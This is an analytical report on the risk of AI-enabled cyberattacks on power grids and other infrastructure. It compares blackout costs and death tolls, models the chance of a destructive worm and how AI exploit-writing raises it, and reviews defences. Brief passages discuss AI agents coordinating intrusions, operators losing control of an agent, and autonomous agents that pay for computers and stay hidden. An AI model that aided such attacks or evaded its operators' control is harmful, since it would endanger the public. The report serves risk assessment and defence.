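GovAI's scenario of 100 million people without power for a week comes to 700 million person-days, which implies an average cost:

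$100 billion ÷ 700 million person-days ≈ $143 per person-day

The scenario is about 12,000 times larger than the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which caused at most about 56,000 customer-days of outage. If each customer was a household of 2.5 people, the scenario is about 5,000 times larger.

The Iberian blackout affected about 55 million people for roughly ten hours, or 23 million person-days. An attacker would have to cause the equivalent of 30 such blackouts to reach GovAI's figure.

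GovAI found no single technical step that would stop an attacker, only the difficulty of coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. It considers $10 billion attacks much easier, possibly because one large blackout could cause that much damage. At the same cost per person, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days without power. The August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada may have come close to that. It began with ordinary faults and affected about 50 million people, many for a day or more. An attacker who could start one cascade of that size might reach $10 billion without wrecking equipment or interfering with repairs.

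Some attackers might want to do even less harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a leading state's hackers preparing to cut off power to about a million customers during a future crisis. They want to do billions of dollars of direct damage, but not enough to make retaliation certain. At GovAI's average rate, even $1 billion of damage would require about 7 million person-days without power. If a million customers are 2.5 million people, the outage would have to last nearly three days.

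### What AI agents could take over

AI agents would help with some parts of coordinating such an attack much more than others, and probably most with breaking in. If people and AI agents split the work as Anthropic estimated they did in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, a team that can now handle ten companies could in principle handle 50 to 100, which is within the range GovAI has in mind.

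Striking at the same moment was already easy. The malware that blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 simply waited for a preset time.

An attack's effect on the grid is harder to work out, because the effect of losing a generator depends on how much power the rest of the system is carrying that day. In *Business Blackout* (2015), a fictional scenario that Lloyd's published with the University of Cambridge, the attackers have to consult power engineers before they can estimate the size of the blackout. An AI agent could do such calculations if it had an accurate model of the grid, but accurate models are hard to get. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that even defenders' assessments of threats to the grid conflict, because of ad hoc modelling methods and errors in the data.

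Secrecy becomes harder with more targets, because the attackers have to keep their access to all of them until the day of the attack. If they have entered 100 sites, and each site has a 2 percent chance of finding them and warning the others, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Agents would make it easier to enter 100 sites, but they would improve these odds only if they were less conspicuous than human intruders. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested failed in more than half of its attempts to take over a machine. But defenders do not always warn each other. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few power companies notice odd traffic, clean the affected machines and tell nobody, partly to protect their reputations.

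Autonomous software might be best suited to prolonging a blackout, because an agent could respond to each repair faster than remote human attackers could. But operators would be cutting connections during the repairs, and an agent running on site would need a powerful computer with its own backup power.

AI agents seem likely to remove much of the shortage of skilled labour for cyberattacks, but to do less about the other obstacles attackers face. This would matter most to groups that lack skilled staff. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have enough people to carry out an attack that causes $100 billion in damage.

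### Why the Lloyd's estimate is so much higher

Lloyd's put the cost of its fictional attack at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, although the blackout affects slightly fewer people than GovAI's. Malware damages 50 of the 676 large generators in the northeastern United States, and the grid collapses across 15 states and Washington, DC, leaving 93 million people without power. Power returns to about half of the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Much of that delay comes from power companies keeping undamaged generators switched off because nobody knows what damaged the others.

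Lloyd's also modelled two worse versions, one with longer outages and one in which the malware damages 100 generators. It gives the average number of days without power across the region for each version, so its figures can be compared with GovAI's.

| Blackout | Person-days | Direct cost | Direct cost per person-day | Cost to the economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 50 to 100 million, if it lasted one to two days on average | Under $10 billion | Under $100 to $200 | No comparable estimate |
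| Lloyd's, mildest version | 352 million | $61 billion | $173 | $243 billion |
| GovAI | 700 million | $100 billion (total damage) | $143 | No comparable estimate |
| Lloyd's, middle version | 751 million | $130 billion | $173 | $544 billion |
| Lloyd's, worst version | 1.29 billion | $223 billion | $173 | $1,024 billion |

The two studies' estimates of direct costs are nearly the same. At the Lloyd's rate of $173 per person-day, GovAI's blackout would cost $121 billion. Lloyd's large figures come from a model of the whole economy over five years, which adds losses from broken supply chains, missed exports and weaker business confidence.

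Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, rejects the Lloyd's totals as far out of line with history. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, so he questions why an outage affecting twice as many people should cost more than 24 times as much. His comparison leaves out duration, which explains part of the difference. The mildest Lloyd's version involves roughly four to seven times as many person-days without power as the 2003 blackout, and its direct cost is at least six times higher, which is not far out of proportion. His objection is much stronger against the five-year totals, which no past blackout supports.

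Those totals rest partly on Lloyd's assumption that market confidence would fall by 5, 10 or 20 percent, depending on the version. These round numbers seem more like judgements than measurements. By comparison, Lloyd's calculated that lost shopping in the mildest version would reduce a quarter's consumption by only 0.61 percent. Its estimates of direct costs are also crude. They rise in exact proportion to the number of days without power, although Lloyd's says that each extra day adds less direct cost than the one before.

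Silicon UK reports a similar gap in a British scenario, where an attack on the country's power and water systems could cost up to £85 billion immediately and £442 billion over five years.

How hard it would be to cause $100 billion in damage depends on which losses are counted. If the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario is right about losses in the wider economy, each person-day without power costs about $690, and 100 million people would have to lose power for only a day and a half. A cascading failure might cause such a blackout without any lasting damage to equipment. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because supply chains and confidence suffer less in a short blackout than in a long one. Still, two analysts could agree on every physical detail of an attack and disagree about whether it passed the threshold, because they counted different losses.

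A $100 billion blackout would cost about as much as the ordinary power interruptions the United States already has each year, which Lloyd's puts at around $96 billion. Two-thirds of that comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. People hardly notice these losses because they are spread over millions of small events. A single blackout of the same cost would be much worse for the people in it, mainly because of the harm to their health and safety.

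### Counting the dead

Deaths caused by blackouts are rarely obvious at the time, so researchers estimate them by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. The three blackouts in the table had different causes, none of them a cyberattack. The death rates are based on rough estimates of how many people lost power and for how long.

| Blackout | Person-days | Deaths above normal | Deaths per million person-days |
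|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | 8 to 16 million | About 90 | 6 to 11 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Perhaps 20 million | 246 (official count) to about 700 | 12 to 35 |
| Spain, April 2025 | About 19 million | 167 (plausible range 28 to 300) | 9 (range 1.5 to 16) |

*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* gives the New York figure as a rise of 28 percent. People aged 65 to 74 were most at risk. Some deaths were accidents, but many probably happened because ordinary tasks became harder. The lifts had stopped, so people climbed stairs. Ambulances took longer to arrive, and pharmacies were closed.

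In Spain, officials confirmed seven deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated about 167 more deaths than normal by the end of the second day after the blackout, mostly among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase on the day itself. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found a similar pattern, with just over 80 extra deaths on each of the two following days.

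Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, which also lost power. In Spain, the excess was no longer clear when measured over a full week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, in which case the figure of 167 overstates how deadly the blackout was. Alternatively, the additional days may have added so much random variation that the increase could not be detected.

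Texas had by far the worst conditions. Millions of people lost heating during a severe freeze, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds from the cold, while journalists who analysed death records put the toll at about 700. Some of these people would have died without the blackout, for example on icy roads, so the rate for Texas overstates the blackout's effect.

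Some Florida nursing homes lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 and others kept it, so comparing them gives a better idea of how much harm came from the outage and how much from the storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die in the first week and about 10 percent more likely to die within 30 days. The comparison is imperfect because the storm may also have been worse where homes lost power.

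At the death rates in the table, GovAI's blackout of 700 million person-days would kill about 4,000 to 25,000 people, leaving aside the statistical range for Spain. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed far more, over 200,000. A blackout could therefore count as a catastrophe by its cost but fall well short of one by its death toll. The death estimate assumes that later days without power are no more dangerous than the first.

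### What a longer blackout does

That assumption is doubtful because many services keep running for a while after the power fails. They use batteries, stored water or diesel, and they stop at different times.

Telephones are among the first services to fail. In the Lloyd's scenario, mobile networks keep working for several hours, until their batteries run down and their generators run out of fuel. People then cannot call an ambulance, and response agencies have trouble finding out which areas need help most.

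If a town has a raised water tank, gravity keeps water flowing after the pumps stop. Once the tank is empty, the pressure falls and people may have no safe drinking water or water to flush toilets. Pumps at sewage works can stop too. In the Lloyd's scenario, sewage spills contaminate a water supply serving 2 million people, and an accident at a chemical plant with a broken backup generator makes 10,000 people ill.

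Hospitals usually have generators, so they can keep treating the sickest patients during a blackout, but generators break down and need fuel. People who depend on oxygen machines or ventilators at home have at most a battery, and may go to hospital when it runs out. A hospital can therefore have more patients than usual while it is trying to save electricity.

A power cut can leave a house cold even while gas still reaches it, because a gas boiler usually needs electricity for its pump and controls. Some people then burn fuel indoors or run a generator in a closed space. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted only about ten hours in mild weather, fires and carbon monoxide poisoning from improvised light, heat and power caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported.

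Most filling stations need electricity to pump petrol and diesel, so the longer a blackout lasts, the harder it is to refuel generators, ambulances and repair crews' vehicles. Power stations can also run short of fuel. In Texas in 2021, some of the outages cut power to equipment that produced and moved natural gas, which left gas-fired power stations with even less fuel.

The harm from a blackout also depends on the time of year and time of day. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* notes that the 2003 blackout happened when people were out and active, and that rescuers had to free people from lifts 800 times. A blackout at night would trap fewer people, while one during a heatwave or a freeze would put many more at risk at home.

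The best evidence on very long outages comes from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Nearly all of its 3.3 million people lost power, and many waited months to get it back. The government adopted an estimate of 2,975 deaths above normal in roughly the five months after the storm. If the average person was without power for three months, there were about ten deaths per million person-days without power, including deaths from the hurricane itself. That rate is no higher than in New York or Spain, so the daily death rate does not necessarily rise as a blackout goes on.

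But Puerto Rico could receive fuel, generators and repair crews from a mainland that still had power. A blackout affecting 100 million people would leave far less help available per person. It would also hit cities where most people live in tall buildings and shops keep little food in stock. If these differences made the death rate ten times higher, GovAI's hypothetical blackout would kill 40,000 to 250,000 people. The upper figure is as high as the tsunami's death toll. No modern blackout has been both this large and this long, so past blackouts provide little evidence on whether ten times is too high or too low.

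Attackers cannot count on a blackout causing the social collapse that some scenarios include. Lloyd's expected looting and riots by the second week of a blackout. Johansmeyer cites a 1978 estimate by Corwin and Miles that up to 80 percent of the economic damage from New York's 1977 blackout came from unrest rather than the loss of power. Yet the city had lost power under similar conditions in 1965 without any unrest. Johansmeyer counts just 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970, although other researchers have counted around 200. He argues that people riot because of grievances they already had, so the state of a society before a blackout probably matters more than how long the blackout lasts.

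The size and layout of the US power system limit the harm an attack could do. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes that the mainland has more than 7,000 power plants on three independent grids. A cascade on one grid would not normally spread to the others, so a nationwide blackout would take at least three successful attacks. A badly damaged grid can also keep essential services running, as Ukraine's did in late 2022 when Russian missiles and drones brought it close to collapse and forced rolling blackouts. Cyberattacks during the war caused only short, limited interruptions.

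### One fault in millions of computers

A failure can also reach many places at once without a cascade if they all run the same software. The largest measured example was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that airlines halted flights, hospitals cancelled operations and banks stopped processing payments, and that the damage came to more than $5 billion.

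The CrowdStrike update reached far more computers than the Slammer worm did, and it did not have to search for them because customers had set up their computers to accept CrowdStrike's updates. Many of these customers were large organisations that other people depended on, so a fault in a small share of the world's computers caused a great deal of disruption.

The CrowdStrike outage cost about $600 per computer, compared with roughly $17,000 for NotPetya. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and told its customers how to repair the machines. Staff often had to repair them by hand, one at a time, but the data was intact, and the company said that more than 97 percent of the affected systems were running again within a week. NotPetya had destroyed data, and the attackers did not help victims recover.

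An attacker who took over a supplier's update system could reach its customers just as quickly, as the attackers behind NotPetya did on a smaller scale through Ukrainian accounting software. One intrusion would replace hundreds, which would solve much of the coordination problem GovAI describes, but the engineering problem would remain. The faulty update crashed office computers, check-in desks and hospital terminals, but it caused no large blackout, because the equipment that controls a grid does not generally depend on such machines from minute to minute. To cause a large blackout, an attacker would need a supplier whose software runs on the grid's own controls, and a payload that works on differently configured equipment at each site.

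Such a fault would do more harm during a blackout. The hospitals that cancelled operations in July 2024 still had light, water and telephones, and staff could go back to paper. In a blackout, hospitals, fuel suppliers and grid operators rely partly on computers to find beds, direct fuel and restart power stations in the right order. An attack that disabled both computers and the power grid could kill more people than the two failures would separately, even if fewer people lost power than in GovAI's scenario.

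## How likely a catastrophe is

No cyberattack has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can work out the chance of one by counting past cases. For a related danger, a worm that destroys data as NotPetya did, Halstead and Righetti made a detailed estimate of the yearly chance and cost, and of how much AI could raise both. Their model leaves out physical damage and worms that rewrite themselves, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of a wrecked grid or a runaway AI agent. But it separates three questions that matter for any cyberweapon: who could build it, who would release it, and how much damage it would do.

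### Who could release a worm, and who would

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five groups by resources, from hobbyists who can spend $1,000 on an operation to states with 1,000 experts and $1 billion. For each group, they estimate the chance that at least one member would release a destructive worm within a year if it had one. They then estimate whether members could build one.

Building the worm requires an exploit and the code that spreads the worm and destroys data. The exploit is the harder part. It must be what the paper calls an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software over a network, gives at least an administrator's powers, needs no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million machines. EternalBlue met this standard. The table gives the paper's median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the three percentages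 before it.

| Attackers | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Can build the exploit | Can build the rest | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lone professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
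| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. Individuals regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until email filters and automatic updates made this much harder. The most advanced exploits now sell for $1 million to $7 million, a price that would fall sharply if thousands of lone hackers could write them.

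Criminal gangs may hold back from a major attack if their malware attracts too much attention. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, never used it for one because cybersecurity researchers were watching it too closely.

States hold back from releasing destructive worms because other governments may retaliate and the worm may spread back to the country that released it. An elite exploit is also valuable for spying, which governments tolerate far more than sabotage. NotPetya is the only destructive worm from a leading state in about 26 years, which suggests a rate of 4 percent a year. War could weaken this restraint. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts that put the yearly chance of war between leading states at 0.4 to 4 percent. If 20 to 50 percent of such wars involved a destructive worm, they would add 0.1 to 2 percentage points to the yearly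 rate.

### From estimates to a probability

If p is the yearly chance of an attack from one group, the chance of an attack from any of the five is:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one group does not attack. With the figures in the table, the result is about 4.2 percent a year, or one attack every 24 years. Two worms did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which is a higher rate of about 13 percent a year. But both used the same leaked exploit, so they are closer to one event than two.

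Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Putting the median answers into the same formula gives 26 percent a year for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. This calculation is cruder than the study's simulations, which use the full range of answers.

The ninefold gap between the authors' estimate and the experts' comes mostly from different views of what governments are willing to do. The experts broadly agreed with the authors about what leading states can do. But the median expert saw a 35 percent chance that at least one leading state would be willing to release a destructive worm in a given year, while the authors put it at 3 percent. Only four experts answered that question, so a few more answers could easily change the 38 percent figure. The same uncertainty about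 willingness applies to the $100 billion attack on the American grid, because GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have the people to carry it out.

### What AI would change

To measure the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagine a study at the end of 2025 that finds that the best AI models enable 25 percent of moderately skilled lone hackers to find a flaw and build an elite exploit for it in three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the models and that the models have no safeguards.

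A simplified calculation changes one number in the table, raising the lone professionals' chance of building the exploit from 0.1 to 25 percent. Their yearly chance of an attack becomes:

0.85 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.017, or 1.7 percent

The chance of an attack from any group rises from 4.2 to 5.8 percent. At $40 billion per attack, which is within the range that Halstead and Righetti use for a worm released today, expected damage rises from about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion a year. (Expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost.)

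The increase is small because most lone hackers would still fail to build the rest of the worm. But a model that can write an elite exploit can probably help with the other code too. If its help made that code certain to work, the lone professionals' chance would be 0.85 × 0.25, or 21 percent. The overall chance would be about 25 percent and expected damage about $9.8 billion, an increase of $8 billion. In the study's simulations, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so much of that range could depend on how much AI helps with the easier half of the work.

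The formula may also understate the danger because it doesn't allow for differences in ability among lone professionals. The 25 percent is supposed to mean that a quarter of individuals can build the exploit, which would be 2,500 people out of 10,000, but the formula uses it as a one-in-four chance that the whole group can. Suppose ten of the 10,000 want to release a worm, and each has a 2 percent chance of building both parts (0.25 × 0.08). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, instead of 1.7 percent. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

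They also asked the respondents for the overall risk directly, with and without the AI condition.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, with the AI condition | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance without it | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without the condition | $15 billion | $10 billion |
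| Expected damage with it | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Overall, the direct answers suggest that the condition would multiply the risk by three to five. The dollar figures deserve less trust, because past worms did about $1 billion of damage a year on average, and Halstead and Righetti themselves consider starting figures of ten or more times that amount implausible.

The survey was a small pilot with 21 respondents in the first wave and 17 in the second, mostly superforecasters. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study. Most of the answers can never be checked for accuracy because they concern a hypothetical test result. The answers are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

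### When the capability might arrive

The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. According to the study's summary, the median superforecaster expected AI to meet the condition in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, though the main text gives 2030 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now say these dates look conservative.

Their main reason is that AI models have suddenly become much better at writing exploits. When Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

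The developer reported these results itself, and its expert teams had very large computing budgets, which a moderately skilled lone hacker would not have. None of the published exploits met all four parts of the elite standard. One came close, but the operating system it attacked runs on too few machines to qualify. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has met their condition, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. But they cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. At the pace AISI has measured, such a model could appear by around the end of 2026.

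A separate forecast suggests that highly autonomous cyber agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every seven months in software engineering and every eight months in hacking. But AISI has since cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking to 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded even that faster trend.

Shortening the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 moves the range from 2028–2030 to between early 2027 and late 2028. Counting from the start of 2026, an eight-month doubling time allows three doublings by the start of 2028 and seven and a half by the end of 2030. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same progress takes 14 to 35 months.

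This calculation assumes that the test tasks measure what such an agent needs. They measure hacking skill, mostly without anyone defending the network. An agent on its own would also have to spend months paying for computers, staying hidden and recovering from its mistakes. The earlier dates are therefore reasonable for hacking skill but much less certain for an agent that could sustain itself.

### The case for doubt

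*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that cyber operations must trade off speed, intensity and control. Attackers work secretly inside systems that other people own and understand better. To do serious damage they need deep access, which takes time. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or get caught, and if they aim for a larger effect, they are more likely to hit unintended targets.

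Past cyberattacks have involved trade-offs between speed, damage and control. Stuxnet's developers kept tight control of it but needed years of preparation. The 2016 attack on Kyiv cut power for only about an hour. NotPetya took roughly six months to prepare and did far more damage, but it also hit companies in Russia. Making a weapon that is quick to build, devastating and easy to control would be much harder than carrying out any of these attacks.

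Maschmeyer's argument explains well why states have gained so little from cyberweapons. It is less reassuring about accidents, because a catastrophe does not require control. Attackers who don't care where the damage falls can give up control to gain speed and intensity, and operators can lose control of an AI agent unintentionally. AI could also weaken the trade-off by reducing the time needed to study each target, although attackers would still have trouble predicting how their commands would affect a plant.

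The states best able to cause a catastrophe also have the most to lose from retaliation, which is another reason to doubt that one is likely. In wartime, they can often destroy a power station more reliably with a missile, and in peacetime they rarely want to do a rival as much damage as possible. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack, but he told Axios that it would hit a few targets or one industry because using the best tools on everything at once would waste them.

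Robert Lee, who heads Dragos, objects on practical grounds that talk of catastrophe distracts from the attacks already under way. His view has some support from 2026, when attackers disrupted American water utilities through controllers that owners had left open to the internet. A utility with a small budget would do better to secure those controllers than to prepare for a runaway AI. This is a good argument about priorities, but it is not a reason to think a catastrophe is less likely.

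### The case for alarm

Other people with long experience expect much worse. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps within one year or five. He named Russia as a possible culprit. None of the other six experts was as definite.

Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worries that AI will help attackers disable backup systems as well as the main ones. That would undermine the manual repairs and spare equipment that have kept past attacks short. He also points out that nobody can control who gets the tools. If he is right, threatening retaliation would deter much less, because a lone hacker has no cities or power stations to threaten. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, says someone could already, in theory, have an AI model pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline.

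Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, is more concerned about the people in charge. If AI both carries out and detects attacks, officials may trust its output too much and order a response they would otherwise have questioned. Some other former officials thought a series of smaller attacks could do as much harm as a single large one.

These opinions deserve some weight because several of the experts have seen classified intelligence. But Axios asked them what worried them most, which tends to produce frightening answers. It also reports no probabilities, and the timeframe of "one year, five years" is too vague to test soon.

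The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The sceptics mostly have in mind governments that want something from an attack and can be deterred, while those who are alarmed think more about accidents, desperate states and individuals with little to lose. Both could be right if deliberate attacks by major powers remain rare while the skills needed for sabotage spread to others. So far, only the skills for breaking into computers have clearly spread, not those for causing physical harm at an industrial plant.

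### Attackers against defenders

AI can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, so better models do not necessarily make attacks more likely. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, software makers can fix the ones attackers would have used, but otherwise attackers will still have flaws to exploit. Halstead and Righetti consider it unclear which side gains more from AI at this stage.

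AI helps attackers write exploits and helps software makers write patches, but it does much less to speed up the installation of patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the release of a more capable model to raise the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months, while owners install the patches. Over a longer period, makers have an advantage because they can search their software for flaws before they sell it. New versions of phone and computer operating systems appear about once a year, so these searches could start to help after 6 to 12 months.

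Owners can patch their systems quickly when they have to. During the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, they patched 80 percent of the servers within ten days and more than 92 percent within 23 days.

Industrial plants patch more slowly than offices and keep their equipment for many years. If a plant replaces its controllers evenly over 12 years, three-quarters of the old ones will still be running after three years. Offices would get the benefit of safer new software within a year or so, but it would take a decade to reach the whole plant.

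Slow patching also limits how much attackers gain when AI writes exploits faster. Suppose an office installs a patch after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, so the office is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, the exposure nearly triples, to 29 days. A plant that waits a year for its next shutdown to install the patch goes from 345 days of exposure to 364, an increase of about 6%.

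The greater danger to industrial plants is that more people become able to attack them. Few hackers have studied unusual industrial controllers, which has protected many plants with known flaws. An AI model that can read the manuals and write the code removes some of this protection at once, while the owner may need years to replace the equipment. AI could therefore make office computers safer while making waterworks easier to attack.

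### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Tests against networks with active defenders would be the most useful evidence of which side is closer to the truth. Mythos has completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial network, but nobody was trying to stop it. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if leading models almost always failed against active defenders. If the models still succeeded about as often as they do without defenders, the trade-off between speed and control would probably be weakening.

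Researchers could also run the experiment that Halstead and Righetti imagined. They would give moderately skilled hackers three months with a leading model, give a similar group the same time without one, and count the elite exploits each group produces. They should also measure how well each group builds the rest of a worm, because in the simplified calculation, AI's effect on that work determines whether it adds less than $1 billion a year or about $8 billion.

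A sharp fall in what brokers pay for elite exploits would suggest that many more people can write them. Until recently prices were rising, and one broker's highest offer went from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. A preliminary count found about one elite exploit a year in real attacks between 2020 and 2024 and five in 2025, but it relied on an AI model to interpret a public database, and nobody outside the study has checked it. None of those exploits came from a hobbyist or a lone criminal, and the first one that did would be a serious warning.

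The clearest sign that mass physical harm was becoming more likely would be a first attack in which a small group got past the safety systems at several plants. Whether states would be willing to cause such harm is harder to judge, because restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of what a government would do in a war it was losing. The 2026 war with Iran gives sceptics some support, since the attacks on American water systems that officials linked to Iran had only local effects. But Iran is not one of the few states that could most plausibly black out a country, and no two of those states have fought each other since acquiring the means to do so.

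## Containing attacks and keeping essential services running

A water company can limit the harm from a foreign government's cyberattack, even though it cannot control whether the attack happens. The attacker has to get into the network, reach the controllers, damage equipment and keep it out of service, and the company can interfere at each step.

### Keeping intruders out

The cheapest measure is to take controllers off the public internet. Many of the intruders who disrupted American water systems in 2026 simply connected to programmable logic controllers that anyone online could reach.

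Owners often secure exposed systems once they are warned. In October 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 control screens for American water systems online, 40 of which let anyone with a browser operate the equipment. Censys alerted the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the software's maker, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent of the screens were still exposed. This is good evidence that warnings work, although nobody knows how many attacks they prevented. The screens all ran the same software, which also helped. A lot of other equipment remained exposed, as the attacks of July 2026 showed.

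Some utilities need remote access because their equipment is far away. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a fictional but typical small water utility whose staff drive one to two hours to reach some pumping stations. Such a utility can put its controllers behind a private connection that only staff can use, but it then has to keep the connection's software up to date.

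AI can help software makers find flaws before attackers do. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government so they could search for flaws with Claude Mythos. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian article based on a *Financial Times* analysis. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

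Finding a vulnerability protects a plant only after somebody has written a patch and the plant has installed it. Installing patches in a hurry can also break things.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several important American services failed within about a week. The table lists the explanations reported in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

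| Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, calendars and online meetings, for about 24 hours | A problem in an earlier upgrade of network capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures, on 13 November | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online services, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
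| National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal communications network | Patching of a flaw found with AI |
| Apple | Several online services | An internal update |

Senior officials told a House committee on 18 November that they had found no evidence of cyberattacks. They repeatedly blamed the tech outages on patching, according to Starks (2026) in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said AI was finding flaws so fast that organisations had to patch many systems at once, which strained systems never built for that pace.

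The public evidence for Warner's explanation is strong only for the NSA outage. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked that outage to patches for PHP. Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI or cybersecurity. The aviation agency was replacing old copper wire. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything".

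Still, four of the five outages followed a change to a working system, a risk plant operators know well. Suppose a plant installs 40 patches a year and each has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage that year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If testing cuts the risk per patch to 0.1 percent, the yearly chance falls to about 4 percent, but the plant remains exposed to attackers while it tests.

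Owners can reduce both risks by patching a few of their less important machines first. A plant could also block outside access to a vulnerable controller until the next planned shutdown. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. Advance notice would let other organisations prepare for a failure, but too much detail could help attackers find the flaw before the patch is ready.

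### Stopping an intruder from reaching the machinery

Dividing a network into zones limits how far attackers can get once they are inside. Office computers go in one zone and controllers in another, and a firewall between them allows only the traffic the plant needs. Office computers can still read the water level in the town's tank, but they cannot send commands to the pump. Some plants use a one-way gateway, which has a transmitter on the controllers' side and only a receiver on the office side, so no message can come back through it.

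Malware can spread widely through a network that isn't divided into zones, as NotPetya did when it spread from a single computer in Ukraine through most of Maersk's network. Dividing a network helps less against an attacker who has taken over the operator's workstation, because that computer is supposed to send commands. Staff also carry laptops and USB sticks between zones, which is how Stuxnet reached equipment with no internet connection.

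Monitoring can catch some of these intruders. Traffic in a control system is much more repetitive than traffic in an office, so a new program sent to the pump's PLC at three in the morning or ten start commands in a minute would stand out. Monitoring software can also check commands against an independent measurement. If the screen shows that the pump is off while a separate electricity meter shows its motor running, something is wrong. This measurement has to come from outside the control system because malware can falsify the system's own readings, as Stuxnet did to deceive both the operators and their software.

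In an office, security software can block suspicious traffic automatically, and mistakes can be corrected afterwards. In a plant, it might block a real emergency command, so alerting a person is often safer. But a small utility may have nobody on duty to receive the alert, and a machine can break before anyone arrives.

### Limits that software cannot override

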